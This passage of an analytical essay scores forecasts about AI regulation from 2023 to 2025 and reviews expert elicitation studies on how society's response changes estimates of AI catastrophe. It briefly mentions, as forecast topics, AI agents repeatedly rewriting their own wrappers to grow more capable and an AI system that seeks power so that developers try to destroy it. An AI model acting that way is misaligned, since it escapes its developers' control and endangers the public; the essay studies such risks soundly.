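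Forecasts also tend to attract attention when things look worst. Modellers rushed to project the Ebola epidemic while it was growing fastest, and unusually fast growth often slows even if nobody acts. Projections made at such moments will therefore look too pessimistic on average. The review by Chretien and colleagues includes only published work, a limit they acknowledge. Its 22 forecasts also concern a single epidemic, so their errors are closely related. Eighteen misses out of 22 is therefore much weaker evidence about forecasters in general than 18 misses about 22 separate dangers would be.

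The problem is worse for extinction. Suppose many worlds each face 20 dangers that could kill everyone. If people avert each danger with 99% probability, about 82% of the worlds survive all 20. If the probability is only 80%, about 1% survive. In both cases, historians in the surviving worlds find the same perfect record, so they can't learn from it alone how good their world is at averting extinction.

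Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn anything about extinction risks from having survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors will tend to underestimate these risks, which they called the "anthropic shadow". Others reply that survival is ordinary evidence of safety, since people are much more likely to survive in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Even if they are right, humanity has faced very few dangers that could plausibly have killed everyone, so its survival doesn't rule out a substantial risk from the next one.

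Smaller disasters leave survivors to describe them whether or not the response works, so they are better evidence of how people react. Researchers could study every outbreak of a certain size or every fishery above a certain tonnage, including little-known ones. They would still have to judge how closely such cases resemble a danger that allows no second attempt. Liberia had time to learn from its first failures, and Canada could close the cod fishery after the stock had collapsed.

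## How forecasters did on AI regulation, 2023 to 2025

Few of the old forecasts of disaster included a probability that anyone would respond. Since 2023, people have published many such probabilities about AI policy, and enough deadlines have passed to check some of them. Most of these forecasts come from four websites. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER) combine their users' probabilities into a single figure. On Manifold, people bet play money and the price serves as the probability.

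The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In early June 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025* put the chance at 47%. Governor Gavin Newsom signed such a law, SB 53, on 29 September, so their forecast scores (0.47 − 1)², or 0.28. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that was certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

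### Legislation

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, took three years to pass. In June 2023, Metaculus users gave a 62% chance that the EU Parliament would agree on its negotiating position by the middle of the month, which it did (*Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act*, 2023). By the time another question closed, users were 99% sure that the Act would cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots (*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models*, 2023). Schoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act* (2021) asked for a date, and the final community forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Act passed.

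Final forecasts can hide earlier mistakes. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) ended at 16% for publication before 25 May 2024, and the Act didn't appear until July. But the top-ranked forecaster's Brier score on this question beat the typical forecaster's by 0.98. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. If it used its normal method here, the typical forecaster averaged at least 0.98, about what someone would get by forecasting 70% throughout, so many people had evidently expected the Act sooner.

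California's SB 1047 would have imposed strict safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. When Manifold's traders put the chance of a veto at about 50%, a participant in the forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asked why it was so far above the usual rate of about 15%. Another replied that Governor Newsom would take the blame personally and wanted to be president. By 20 September 2024, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* put the chance of a veto at 77% and of a signature at 17%. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later, and Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) closed with a 1% chance of it becoming law. He also signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*, so a forecaster who expected California to regulate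 AI in some way was right.

New York's RAISE Act, another law on the safety of the most powerful models, passed the legislature in June 2025. Users of Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) gave it a 59% chance of becoming law, after the forecast rose 28 percentage points in a single day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December.

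Forecasters thought Congress was very unlikely to regulate AI before 2026. The final forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* was 1%, and the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* suggests the consensus was about the same in early June. No qualifying law passed. President Trump did sign the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) counts it as enacted AI legislation, but the question's background note excluded it because it regulates what people publish rather than AI systems. If the question had counted the act, the 1% forecast would have had a squared error of 0.98 instead of 0.0001.

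The four traders in Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* were more hopeful. In April 2025 they gave a 34% chance of binding national safety requirements before 2026. Their prices also made such a law more likely before 2029 than before 2030, which is impossible, so the 34% deserves little weight. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 10% in October 2024. Traders in Manifold's question of the same name put the chance at 21% in June 2025, with much less time left. Neither government introduced a licence.

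Congress also came close to stopping the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Metaculus question *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium* (2025) opened only a day before the vote, so its 0.1% forecast shows hardly any foresight. The Republicans who opposed the ban cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). A trader on the Manifold market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* welcomed the result but noted that Senator Marsha Blackburn's reasons hadn't included existential risk. The vote is therefore weak evidence about how Congress responds to the danger of a catastrophe.

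### Executive orders

President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was an 88.5% chance that the order would be revoked or materially amended before November 2028. The question was easy by then, because the Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order (Improve the News, *Will Trump rescind Biden's AI safety order*).

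The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government details about them before release. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting requirements remain* still gave this requirement a 29% chance of lasting until the end of the year. According to Fortune (2025), the requirement ended when the order did.

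Some predictions can't be scored because they came without a probability. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* revisits one of these, that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the courts would have the final word. He signed the order on 11 December 2025, and the prediction about the courts is still unresolved.

### Company risk ratings

Forecasts about companies are scarcer. The most useful come from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they were mostly junior AI professionals, and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

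Respondents to the survey estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the danger from its models during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

A higher rating is a form of response, because OpenAI's safety policy ties stronger safeguards to higher ratings, but the rating also depends on what the models can do. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much AI could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It suggests they also overestimated OpenAI's incentive to play down the risk, though this probably mattered less. Many respondents who explained their forecasts made a similar mistake about a test of hacking skill, expecting laboratories to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. So forecasters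 may have slightly underrated companies' willingness to report danger, but these forecasts don't show whether a company would slow down because of it.

### Public opinion

Respondents to the same survey expected the public to worry more than it did. About 0.4% of Americans had been naming computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected that share to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached 0.625%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a low round number. A few forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses or safety fears to draw attention.

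AI advanced about as fast as the respondents expected. For instance, they predicted that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. On this question, they predicted progress well but overestimated the reaction, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias. The measure of reaction is narrow, though, because people can want regulation without thinking AI is the country's biggest problem. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 41% of Americans think federal regulation of AI won't go far enough, while 27% think it will go too far.

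### The scores

The table gives one forecast for each yes-or-no question. "Final" means the last forecast before the question closed.

| Question | Forecast | How far ahead | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Parliament agrees its position on the AI Act by mid-June 2023 | 62%, Metaculus | Under two weeks | Yes | 0.14 |
| AI Act covers foundation models | 99%, Metaculus | Final | Yes | 0.00 |
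| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16%, Good Judgment Open | Final | No | 0.03 |
| Newsom signs SB 1047 | 17%, Manifold | 9 days | No | 0.03 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 47%, Manifold | 16 weeks | Yes | 0.28 |
| RAISE Act becomes law before 7 February 2026 | 59%, Good Judgment Open | Under a month | Yes | 0.17 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 1%, RAND Forecasting Initiative | About 7 months | No | 0.00 |
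| National AI safety requirements in force before 2026 | 34%, Manifold | About 8 months | No | 0.12 |
| US or California licence for large training runs before 2026 | 10%, Metaculus | About 14 months | No | 0.01 |
| Ban on state AI rules becomes law | 0.1%, Metaculus | A day at most | No | 0.00 |
| A president revokes or amends the 2023 order | 88.5%, Metaculus | Final | Yes | 0.01 |
| Reporting duty survives to the end of 2025 | 29%, Metaculus | About 11 months | No | 0.09 |
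| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating in 2025 | 60%, AI Digest | About a year | Yes | 0.16 |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating in 2025 | 30%, AI Digest | About a year | Yes | 0.49 |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy rating in 2025 | 65%, AI Digest | About a year | Yes | 0.12 |

The first nine rows concern new regulation. Their probabilities add up to 3.4, so forecasters expected three or four of these events, and four happened. If forecasters strongly underestimated how likely legislatures were to act, the gap would have been bigger, but a moderate tendency to do so could easily go unnoticed in nine overlapping questions. The whole table covers only about eight separate matters: the AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the lack of a federal law, the ban on state rules, Biden's order and OpenAI's ratings. These are too few to show a general tendency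 in either direction.

The scores depend heavily on when the forecasts were made. The eight made more than three months ahead average 0.16, and the seven later ones average 0.05. It would be fairer to compare forecasts made at the same point in each question's life. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier review of forecasts about AI progress, took each forecast a quarter of the way through.

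Some questions are never scored. The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its policy in April 2025. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), users gave a 90% chance that the government would find a model had passed a computing threshold used in Biden's order. Metaculus annulled the question, probably because Trump had revoked the order. If questions tend to go unscored when an institution abandons a safeguard, the remaining scores will make institutions look more reliable than they are.

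### The 2023 workshop

The fullest set of forecasts about AI policy, and one of the earliest, came from a two-day workshop that Metaculus held in spring 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development. About 20 people took part, including technical experts, policy experts and Metaculus's professional forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction, and asked experts which developments would lead to each. Teams then forecast how likely various policies were and what effects they would have. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the medians as authoritative.

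| Policy or commitment | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | Not adopted |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | Not adopted |
| API restrictions and model export controls by 2027 | 5% | Not adopted |
| Usage-tracking software on chips by 2028 | 7% | Open |
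| US–China treaty on openness about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Open |
| Three leading laboratories jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Appeals for limits in 2026, which may not count as a commitment |

Participants called mandatory reporting unlikely. Biden ordered it about six months later, but Trump ended it before the deadline. The forecast scores 0.72 if the question was whether such a duty would ever exist by 2026, and 0.02 if it was whether the duty would be in force at the deadline. Participants underestimated how quickly a government could act, but perhaps not how soon that action could be reversed.

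Two of the other policies, an API restriction and an export control, concerned agents that improve themselves. These agents combine a language model with a program, called a wrapper, that lets the model plan and act. The worry was that an agent would repeatedly rewrite its own wrapper, becoming more capable each time. The API restriction would stop models from using their own APIs, the interfaces through which software normally reaches a model. The export control would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a set level of power.

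Participants gave self-improvement of this kind a 90% chance if governments adopted one or neither of the two policies, and a 60% chance if they adopted both. Looking at API restrictions alone, they gave 90% without them and 67% with them. That 67% includes cases where export controls also exist. Since participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance and both policies a 5% chance, five in seven of the cases with API restrictions would have both. The figures then fit together only if the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions but no export controls is about 85%:

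(5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × 85% ≈ 67%

Taken literally, this means API restrictions do little by themselves, although the workshop's report singles them out as especially promising. But medians from half a dozen people don't have to be consistent with one another. Participants also expected about four organisations to be at the forefront when transformative AI arrived, yet gave at least a 51% chance that more than ten would be there in 2030.

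The 60% is a response-conditional estimate, which assumes that governments adopt both policies. Participants thought this very unlikely, so the all-things-considered estimate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90%, or 88.5%. If governments would be more likely to adopt the policies after seeing an agent start to improve itself, the gap between 90% and 60% understates what the policies would achieve if they were imposed regardless of what governments had seen.

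Several teams thought a warning event would make governments more likely to act. They gave the United States a 30% chance of limiting computing power for training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't, so they considered a limit unlikely even after a warning. The United States set no such limit. A moderate catastrophe was one serious enough for a head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The teams gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

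The forecasters were more hopeful about political attention, giving a 40% chance that both main candidates would meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate. In the only debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, Harris mentioned AI in passing and Trump said nothing substantial about it.

### Passing a rule and lowering the risk

A forecasting question about whether a law will be adopted can resolve "yes" long before the law changes what companies do. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but most of its obligations weren't due until 2 August 2026, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The EU then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A forecaster who correctly predicted adoption could still have been badly wrong about when developers would have to comply.

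Yes-or-no outcomes also don't show how strong a law is. California rejected SB 1047 and a year later passed SB 53, which requires less of developers and relies more on transparency. That counts as one failure and one success, but SB 53 may do less to prevent a catastrophe than SB 1047 would have. Of the forecasts covered here, only the workshop's estimate a danger with and without a policy, and nobody adopted those policies.

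More forecasts will soon reach their deadlines, although Matthew Barnett's forecast of American safety rules before 2035 has years left. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 26% chance that a new federal law or order would impose a safety requirement, such as mandatory incident reporting, on AI companies that year. After the July incident, a federal task force told developers to report incidents, so how the market resolves may depend on whether that instruction is binding and whether it came from an executive order.

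## What elicitation studies show about expected response

The 2023 policy workshop's estimates of the danger with and without a policy came from only a handful of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports similar comparisons by a much larger group, made in a Delphi study. In such a study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they read one another's answers and reasons, and may change their own answers. This study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

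### The same risks in two scenarios

The researchers listed 24 kinds of risk, ranging from scams and biased decisions to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected over the next five years. Someone who gave 20 points to the top level was giving a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. Experts judged only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They rated it under two scenarios:

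- *Business as usual*: organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further mitigations aimed at AI.
- *Pragmatic mitigations*: organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks from AI.

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
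|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

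In this study, a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Partly for this reason, its percentages are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments. Tournament forecasters gave a 0.01–0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their definition required about 800 million deaths.

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table shows five of the risks with the highest estimates under business as usual.

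| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | About 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | About 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | About 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | About 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | About 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapon design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm and a combined category of inequality and unemployment. The percentages can't be added because the categories overlap. For example, if an AI system helped somebody make a biological weapon, the harm could count under both of the first two rows.

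Mitigations lowered estimates most, in percentage points, for risks that started high. The researchers offer three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on reducing them may already have begun, or high figures may have further to fall. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because power centralisation and competitive dynamics started within 1.5 points of each other, yet mitigations cut the first by about two-fifths and the second by more than half. Perhaps experts thought shared rules could restrain competition, but that the companies best placed to spread the benefits of AI more widely gain from keeping those benefits to themselves. One participant made roughly that argument about power. The comparison is shaky, however, because different experts rated the two risks and both starting figures have a margin of error of around five points or more.

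### What the experts had to fill in

"Pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" could mean a voluntary code of conduct or a licensing law. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they worried that a more exact one, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, would push experts towards a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result, which makes the comparison between scenarios noisier. In a pilot, six experts took the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future, which could still include many different policies.

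In their written comments, experts described some of the measures they had imagined. One who rated toxic content listed better safety filters, labels on AI-generated media, pressure from advertisers and action against harassment. Another, who rated discrimination, listed bias audits, more varied training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulations. The measures could reasonably differ between risks, but the question did not ensure that two experts rating the same risk had the same measures in mind.

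The scenario also specifies effort, but not whether that effort succeeds. The expert on discrimination kept a 20% chance of severe harm because they expected some organisations to apply the measures unevenly or get round them. A colleague who assumed the measures would work as intended would presumably have given a lower figure. The gap can be large, as it was between Rohin Shah's estimates for the case where longtermists try hard and the case where they succeed.

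"Business as usual" was also open to interpretation, because the scenario didn't specify whether it included laws that had passed but weren't yet in force, such as most of the EU's AI Act.

The same experts rated both scenarios, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Giving the same figures with and without new safeguards would imply that the safeguards were useless. Average severity ratings were lower with safeguards for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. A habit of rating the second scenario slightly lower would explain such similar reductions for risks as different as scams and environmental harm. The similarity could also mean that experts believe modest effort helps modestly with almost every risk. Assigning each scenario to a different group of experts would have helped to separate these explanations.

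The published results include no estimate of how likely either scenario is. The researchers asked how much harm each risk would do, who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not how feasible the mitigations were. Readers therefore can't calculate an overall risk. Suppose the two scenarios were the only possibilities, and let m be the chance of pragmatic mitigations. The overall chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be

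12% × m + 21.5% × (1 − m)

The formula gives 19.6% if m is 20%, and 13.9% if m is 80%. The real range is wider, because governments could also weaken existing safeguards or go well beyond pragmatic measures and halt development. The formula also works only if the experts gave the risk they would expect after observing that mitigations had been adopted, rather than the risk if someone imposed them. The wording of the scenarios doesn't settle which they gave.

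Climate researchers have used a similar design. In "Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely" (2019), Emily Ho and colleagues asked experts about emissions in 2100 under business as usual and under a climate policy. The experts compared possible ranges of emissions two at a time, and the researchers turned these comparisons into probabilities. The experts differed widely, but they were all judging one measurable quantity, carbon dioxide emissions, whereas the AI experts had to put deaths, lost money and lost privacy on a single scale. In both fields, an overall forecast still requires a probability that the policy will happen.

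### Whether expected response explains the disagreement

The Delphi study shows that experts think a response would reduce the risk, but it doesn't show whether they disagree about AI because they expect different responses. The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. The two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, reading, debating online and talking in pairs. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

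Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the study, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence of how much experts and forecasters disagree in general. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

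The Forecasting Research Institute names four of the main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed human abilities in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to the danger

It doesn't say how much each contributes to the gap. The participants' forecasts of particular responses give some idea of what the last one involves. The table shows median forecasts for events by 2030, with the concerned group's figure first in each cell.

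| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 36% / 50% | 18% / 0.10% | 27.8% / 0.14% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.10% | 22.2% / 0.12% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.8% / 0.10% |
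| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that has sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.8% / 0.12% |

Participants never stated the figures in the last column. The researchers calculated them by rearranging the law of total probability:

P(D|not R) = (P(D) − P(D|R) × P(R)) / (1 − P(R))

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone estimates the overall risk at 20%, the chance of an event at 35%, and the risk if the event happens at 28%. These estimates imply a risk of 15.7% if it doesn't.

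The table shows that the concerned group expected some government action. They thought it very likely that the United States would require testing, while the sceptics thought it unlikely. Sceptics were slightly more hopeful on the separate question about AI regulation. The groups probably differed more over whether responses would be good enough. One sceptic wrote that AI experts underestimate how many guardrails there will be and how useful imperfect ones are. Concerned participants argued that commercial and political incentives would make companies careless, and that coordination between countries looked hard.

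The two groups still disagree when their forecasts assume the same response. If the world enforced a pause, the median concerned participant would still put the risk at 9%, a hundred times the sceptics' figure. A pause would close more than half of the original gap in percentage points, but neither group gave it more than a 5% chance of happening. The questions also cover only the period to 2030. Most of the responses that would matter for a catastrophe in 2080 would come later, and the groups may have expected very different things of them.

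### Responses that look like bad news

The concerned group's estimate of the risk would be 30% if developers tried to destroy an AI system that had sought power, compared with 17.8% if this didn't happen. The estimate is higher even though the developers would be responding to a danger. The question specified a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, and companies rarely destroy something that expensive, so the attempt would show that something alarming had happened. The higher estimate therefore doesn't imply that requiring developers to respond this way would increase the risk.

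Judging by the participants' comments, Rosenberg and colleagues think most of them took into account what a policy's adoption would reveal about the danger. The table therefore doesn't show what anyone thought a policy would achieve by itself. Mandatory testing seems to make no difference to either group's median. Participants may have considered it useless, or they may have thought it would help but would be adopted only if the danger were greater than they had thought. They spent at most ten minutes on that question and gave few reasons.

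Forecasters can also raise or lower their estimates in response to deaths caused by AI. The organisers asked about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In a version meant to take about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the 23% they gave if no such events occurred. More time may have led people to consider how society would react to the deaths. Changes in the wording or in who answered could also have produced the drop, since a few different answers could shift the median in a group of only 11 people.

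The sceptics moved the other way, from 0.32% in the quick forecast to 1.3% in the longer one. They tended to believe that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well if it began to. Two rounds of deaths, the second larger than the first, would suggest they were wrong about both. The event is informative for them largely because it includes a failure to respond to the first round.

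### How much of the sceptics' optimism is trust in society

Sceptics doubted that society could handle every danger from AI. They gave a median 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

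Timing and response are hard to separate because a society with four centuries to prepare will make more attempts at regulation than one with two decades, even if its governments are no more competent. A sceptic who came to believe in the earlier date might therefore lose much of her confidence in society's response without changing her opinion of governments. It is reasonable to list timing and response as separate sources of disagreement, but not to assign each a simple share of the gap in estimates.

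Some of the expected response would come after a disaster had begun. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. The sceptics' figure is about eight times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that survivors would respond successfully. A response by survivors could prevent extinction, but it would not help a government trying to avoid mass deaths.

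### Forecasters who changed their minds about the response

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave society's reaction as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public attitudes had made it more likely that people would slow or stop AI research. Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected, even though expectations had been fairly high. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

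That admission is an example of what Schubert called sleepwalk bias. The other two cases suggest that the reaction in spring 2023 was stronger than some worried experts had predicted. But three people are far too few to establish a general bias, and correcting the omission lowered the third participant's estimate by only three points. Sleepwalk bias of that size would explain little of the gap between the groups.

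Nobody knows yet whether these three were right to become more hopeful, and most of the project's questions have deadlines in 2030. Comments from the institute's 2026 panel are more recent evidence that expected response affects experts' forecasts, but the panel's published figures don't show how much a better or worse response would change the risk.

### When the question includes the response

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for the events that would most change people's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. In interviews between May 2022 and October 2023, 21 experts and three superforecasters suggested events that would shift their estimates. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

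The researchers ranked the questions by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. The person in the earlier illustration, who would put the risk at 28% with an event and 15.7% without it, would lose about 2% of her uncertainty by learning whether it happened. Learning for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe would remove 100%.

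The researchers compared a set of questions with popular ones from forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question in that set was about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, by 2050. On average, its answer would remove 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A question from a forecasting website about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. This difference doesn't show how much the superforecasters thought restrictions would help, because a question can also score low when forecasters are nearly sure of the answer.

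The top question also combines at least two pieces of news, that AI has killed many people and that society has failed to deal with it. Forecasters can therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about how much a response would help. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both put the probability of extinction at 0.4%, rising to 8% if both things happen. For each of them, this combined event has a *relative risk* of 20, which is the probability of extinction given the event divided by the probability before learning of it. One believes that a good response after the deaths would cut the risk to 1%. The other thinks the risk would stay at 8% whatever people did, because any AI able to kill on that scale would already be beyond control.

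A failed response may also be a sign of other problems. Governments are more likely to fail when the danger develops quickly or when they are generally incompetent, and both conditions would also raise the risk from later AI systems. Even a forecaster who separated the deaths from the response would have to distinguish the risk caused by the failure from the risk caused by these conditions.

With so few forecasters, one person's answers can also determine an average. If seven of eight people thought a question would remove 0.1% of their uncertainty and the eighth thought it would remove 50%, the mean would be 6.34%, the same as for the top question. Nothing suggests that the real answers looked like this, but we can't rule it out from the mean alone. Forecasters also made some of the project's forecasts in a minute or less.

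Averages of relative risks are even more sensitive to individuals. The largest relative risks tend to come from the people who were least worried at first, because no probability can exceed 100%. Someone who starts at 17% can multiply his estimate by at most about six, whereas someone who starts at 0.1% can multiply hers by 20 and still only reach 2%. McCaslin and colleagues had to use such averages for one diagram because their experts had answered different sets of questions. They multiplied the experts' average extinction estimate, 17%, by the average relative risk for each event. If one expert in such a group had moved from 0.1% to 2%, she could have raised the group's figure more than a colleague who moved from 20% to 60%.

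## How to word a question so that the assumed response is clear

McCaslin and colleagues told their forecasters exactly which event to assume before asking them about extinction. Most surveys of AI risk leave respondents to choose their own assumption about how society will react. A survey designer can handle that assumption in five main ways.

| Design | What it measures | Work for the respondent | Typical misreading |
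|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about response | Whatever each respondent assumes, probably a best guess in most cases | One number | Some respondents assume that nobody reacts |
| Instruction to include every possible response | All-things-considered estimate | One number, but more to think about | Readers take it for the danger if nobody acts |
| Business-as-usual scenario | Business-as-usual estimate | One number and a scenario to read | Readers take it for a prediction |
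| Named policy package | Response-conditional estimate | One number and a policy to read | Respondents assume that the policy works |
| Full set | Chance of a response, and risk with and without it | At least three numbers for each response | Readers take "without it" to mean "without any response" |

Leaving society's response unspecified is the easiest option and keeps results comparable with earlier surveys, but it also keeps their ambiguity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the main AI Impacts question word for word. Their median answer was 10%, but as with the researchers' answers, the wording doesn't make clear what response this estimate assumes.

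Question writers can add a sentence asking respondents to account for every societal response they think possible. Asking only for an "all-things-considered" view could be misunderstood, because people who discuss AI forecasts online often use that phrase to mean a view that takes other experts' opinions into account, as opposed to the forecaster's own "inside view". A respondent who understood it that way might move towards the expert consensus without thinking about governments.

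Business-as-usual wording is harder to get right. The Harvard audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the instruction "assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This rules out new regulation but not safety work by the companies. Existing laws impede companies a little, so a literal reader might have imagined a world with fewer rules than today's.

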